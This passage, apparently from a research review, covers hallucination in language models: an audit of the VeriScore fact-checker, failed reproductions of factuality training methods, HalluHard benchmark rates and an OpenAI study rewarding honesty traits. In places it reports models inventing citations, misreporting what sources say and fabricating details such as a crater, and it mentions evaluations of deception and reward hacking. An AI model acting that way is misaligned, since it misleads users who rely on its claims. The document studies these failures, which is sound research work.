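A comparison may find no difference because the models are equally factual or because the test cannot distinguish them. To check VeriScore, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, using web search results and without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labelled. VeriScore's verdict matched theirs on 84% of the 203 claims where they agreed.

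On those 203 claims, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so the precision scores are probably too low. In the untrained model's biographies, VeriScore accepted about 35 of every 100 claims. If the same rates applied there, the search results would support 34 of the accepted claims and 23 of the rejected ones, or 57 in all.

That would also shrink the differences between models. On these figures, VeriScore accepts 60% of supported claims and 2% of unsupported ones, so a real improvement of ten points would appear as about six. The calculation is rough, because the audit mixed biographies with other answers and left out claims on which the two labellers disagreed, but it suggests that the benchmark could miss a modest gain. The audit also tested only how well VeriScore judges claims against the evidence it has found, and the labellers too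 counted a true claim as unsupported if it had no evidence online.

The relevance filter had a similar weakness. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so it made every model's output look less relevant than it was.

Changing the evidence had a larger effect than changing the training method. Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies again, using each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote at length, and from 35% to 14% for the untrained one. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. FactGRPO and FLAME also moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it. The difference was significant for FactGRPO, so a paper that had used only Wikipedia could have reported it as a success.

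Other parts of the procedure are unstable too:

- Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.
- Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1 on identical biographies from 0.44 to 0.33.
- A different judge, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the rest.
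- Answers without any claims get a precision of zero, and leaving them out raises FAITH's precision on the general factual requests from 10% to 78%.

### What the failed reproductions establish

The results don't refute the original papers. Chen and colleagues trained all of their model's weights for about nine times as many steps, and a small adapter trained briefly could easily miss a gain that full training would produce. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge this for FactGRPO, saying that their run in the original setting tests only a tenth of the published training rather than the method itself. They ran each method once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs. They also tested only one model on the common benchmark, which was already instruction-tuned and so may have had less to gain than the pretrained models in some earlier work.

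FLAME is meant to train a model on its own answers to factual questions. The common comparison put it at a particular disadvantage because the model instead learned from answers written by Llama 2 70B, a much larger and older model. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the idea works.

The reproductions are much better evidence about how well the methods transfer to other models. A developer who applies a published method, with its published settings, to a different model on a modest budget should not expect a more factual model, and with FAITH or FactGRPO could get a considerably worse one. The released code also often differed from the paper. For instance, the learning rate in KnowRL's configuration was ten times the published value. The researchers wrote to all five teams about such discrepancies, but only FAITH's developers had replied by the time the reproductions were published.

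Noise in VeriScore is unlikely to explain published gains as large as FactGRPO's 21 points on biographies. Those gains could still depend on the evidence source, on irrelevant claims or on the untrained model's low starting score, which was 25.9% in the original paper and 35.8% in the reproduction. A full-length run scored against several evidence sources would distinguish between these explanations.

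### Hallucination in deployed models

Commercial models receive far more training than these research models and do well on older tests. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers about 95% of SimpleQA questions correctly. It also cites OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which reports hallucination rates as low as about 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics, even without web access.

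HalluHard tests less familiar knowledge. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation, so each conversation has three answers to grade. Except in programming, the model being tested must cite a source for each factual claim. The judge searches for the source, opens the full text, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In programming, a whole answer counts as a hallucination if it uses a package, function or argument that doesn't exist.

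These are the average rates over the four subjects:

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | – |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 64.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.8% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 76.8% | – |

The figures are so much higher than on LongFact partly because the standard is stricter. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so the table doesn't give the share of statements that are false. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on whether the source was real and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

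Web search mostly fixed invented sources. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Misreported content was harder to remove, and even with search, 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's had no support in the source they cited. For example, one model cited the real SimpleQA paper as saying that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reward that only checks whether a citation exists would miss this kind of error.

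The comparison gives little support to Li and Ng's idea that training models to reason makes them hallucinate more. Reasoning lowered the hallucination rate for both OpenAI models and made almost no difference for DeepSeek's. But more reasoning did not always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Fan and colleagues point out that longer reasoning tends to produce longer answers, with more claims and so more chances for error.

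The researchers also used 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. Some were about invented artworks and research papers, and others were about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to give a guess some chance of being right. If so, testing abstention with made-up names, which are easy to use, will make a model look more cautious than it is on the questions where users need caution most.

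None of this shows how much a reward for correctness contributed. GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than GPT-5, but the two models may also differ in pretraining data, supervised examples and several kinds of reinforcement learning, and laboratories seldom disclose which algorithm or reward caused a change. GPT-5-mini abstained much more often than o4-mini on SimpleQA, as we would expect if errors had been penalised, but other changes could also have caused this. To isolate the effect of a reward, a laboratory has to train two versions of a model that differ only in the reward.

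### A controlled test at OpenAI

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether rewarding good conduct in one set of situations would improve it in others. They defined fifteen traits, several of which concern honesty. Truthfulness, for instance, means keeping to the strongest claim the evidence supports, and metacognitive transparency means making assumptions and uncertainty visible. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in fields such as health, law and engineering, with criteria for judging the response.

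One model trained on a mixture of 95% ordinary reinforcement learning data and 5% trait data. The baseline trained on ordinary data alone, with the same amount of compute. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait model scored 0.542 for truthfulness, compared with 0.371 for the baseline, and 0.467 for metacognitive transparency, compared with 0.323. It also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered topics including deception, reward hacking and health advice. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

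In one published example, a user asks for an encyclopaedia paragraph that presents a hospital explosion as a confirmed airstrike and describes the crater, although the only sources are local videos and activists' statements. The baseline model invents a circular crater several metres wide. The trait model reports the explosion, attributes the airstrike claim to the activists and notes the lack of independent forensic analysis.

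The most useful control for testing the effect of the reward kept the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. It significantly improved none of ten representative evaluations, while the trait reward significantly improved seven. The conversations alone were therefore not enough to produce the gain, which depended on what was rewarded.

More frequent refusal explains only part of the improvement. The trait model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that neither model had refused. The trait model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, with a truthfulness score of 0.544 compared with 0.377 for the baseline. It also answered 76.2% of graduate-level science questions correctly,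 compared with 71.5% for the baseline, so the extra caution had not reduced its knowledge.

The trait model's honesty also held up better than the baseline's when a prompt told the models to play a bad medical adviser who gives inaccurate and overconfident guidance. The trait model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the baseline's fell from 0.395 to 0.144.

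The study has limits as evidence about factual accuracy. Its truthfulness score measures how well a response handles evidence and uncertainty, and a model could do well on it without having learned any more facts. Many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't repeat them. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, compared with 9.1 across all 53. The error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs. The paper also doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm.

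Even so, the result contrasts with the rubric training that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, where most of the reward was for including something and medical answers became less accurate. OpenAI's published criteria include several that require the model to hold back, such as by withdrawing a claim it can't verify or not inventing citations. That difference may explain why the two rewards had opposite effects on false claims, but nobody has yet tested this by training the same model with both kinds of criteria.
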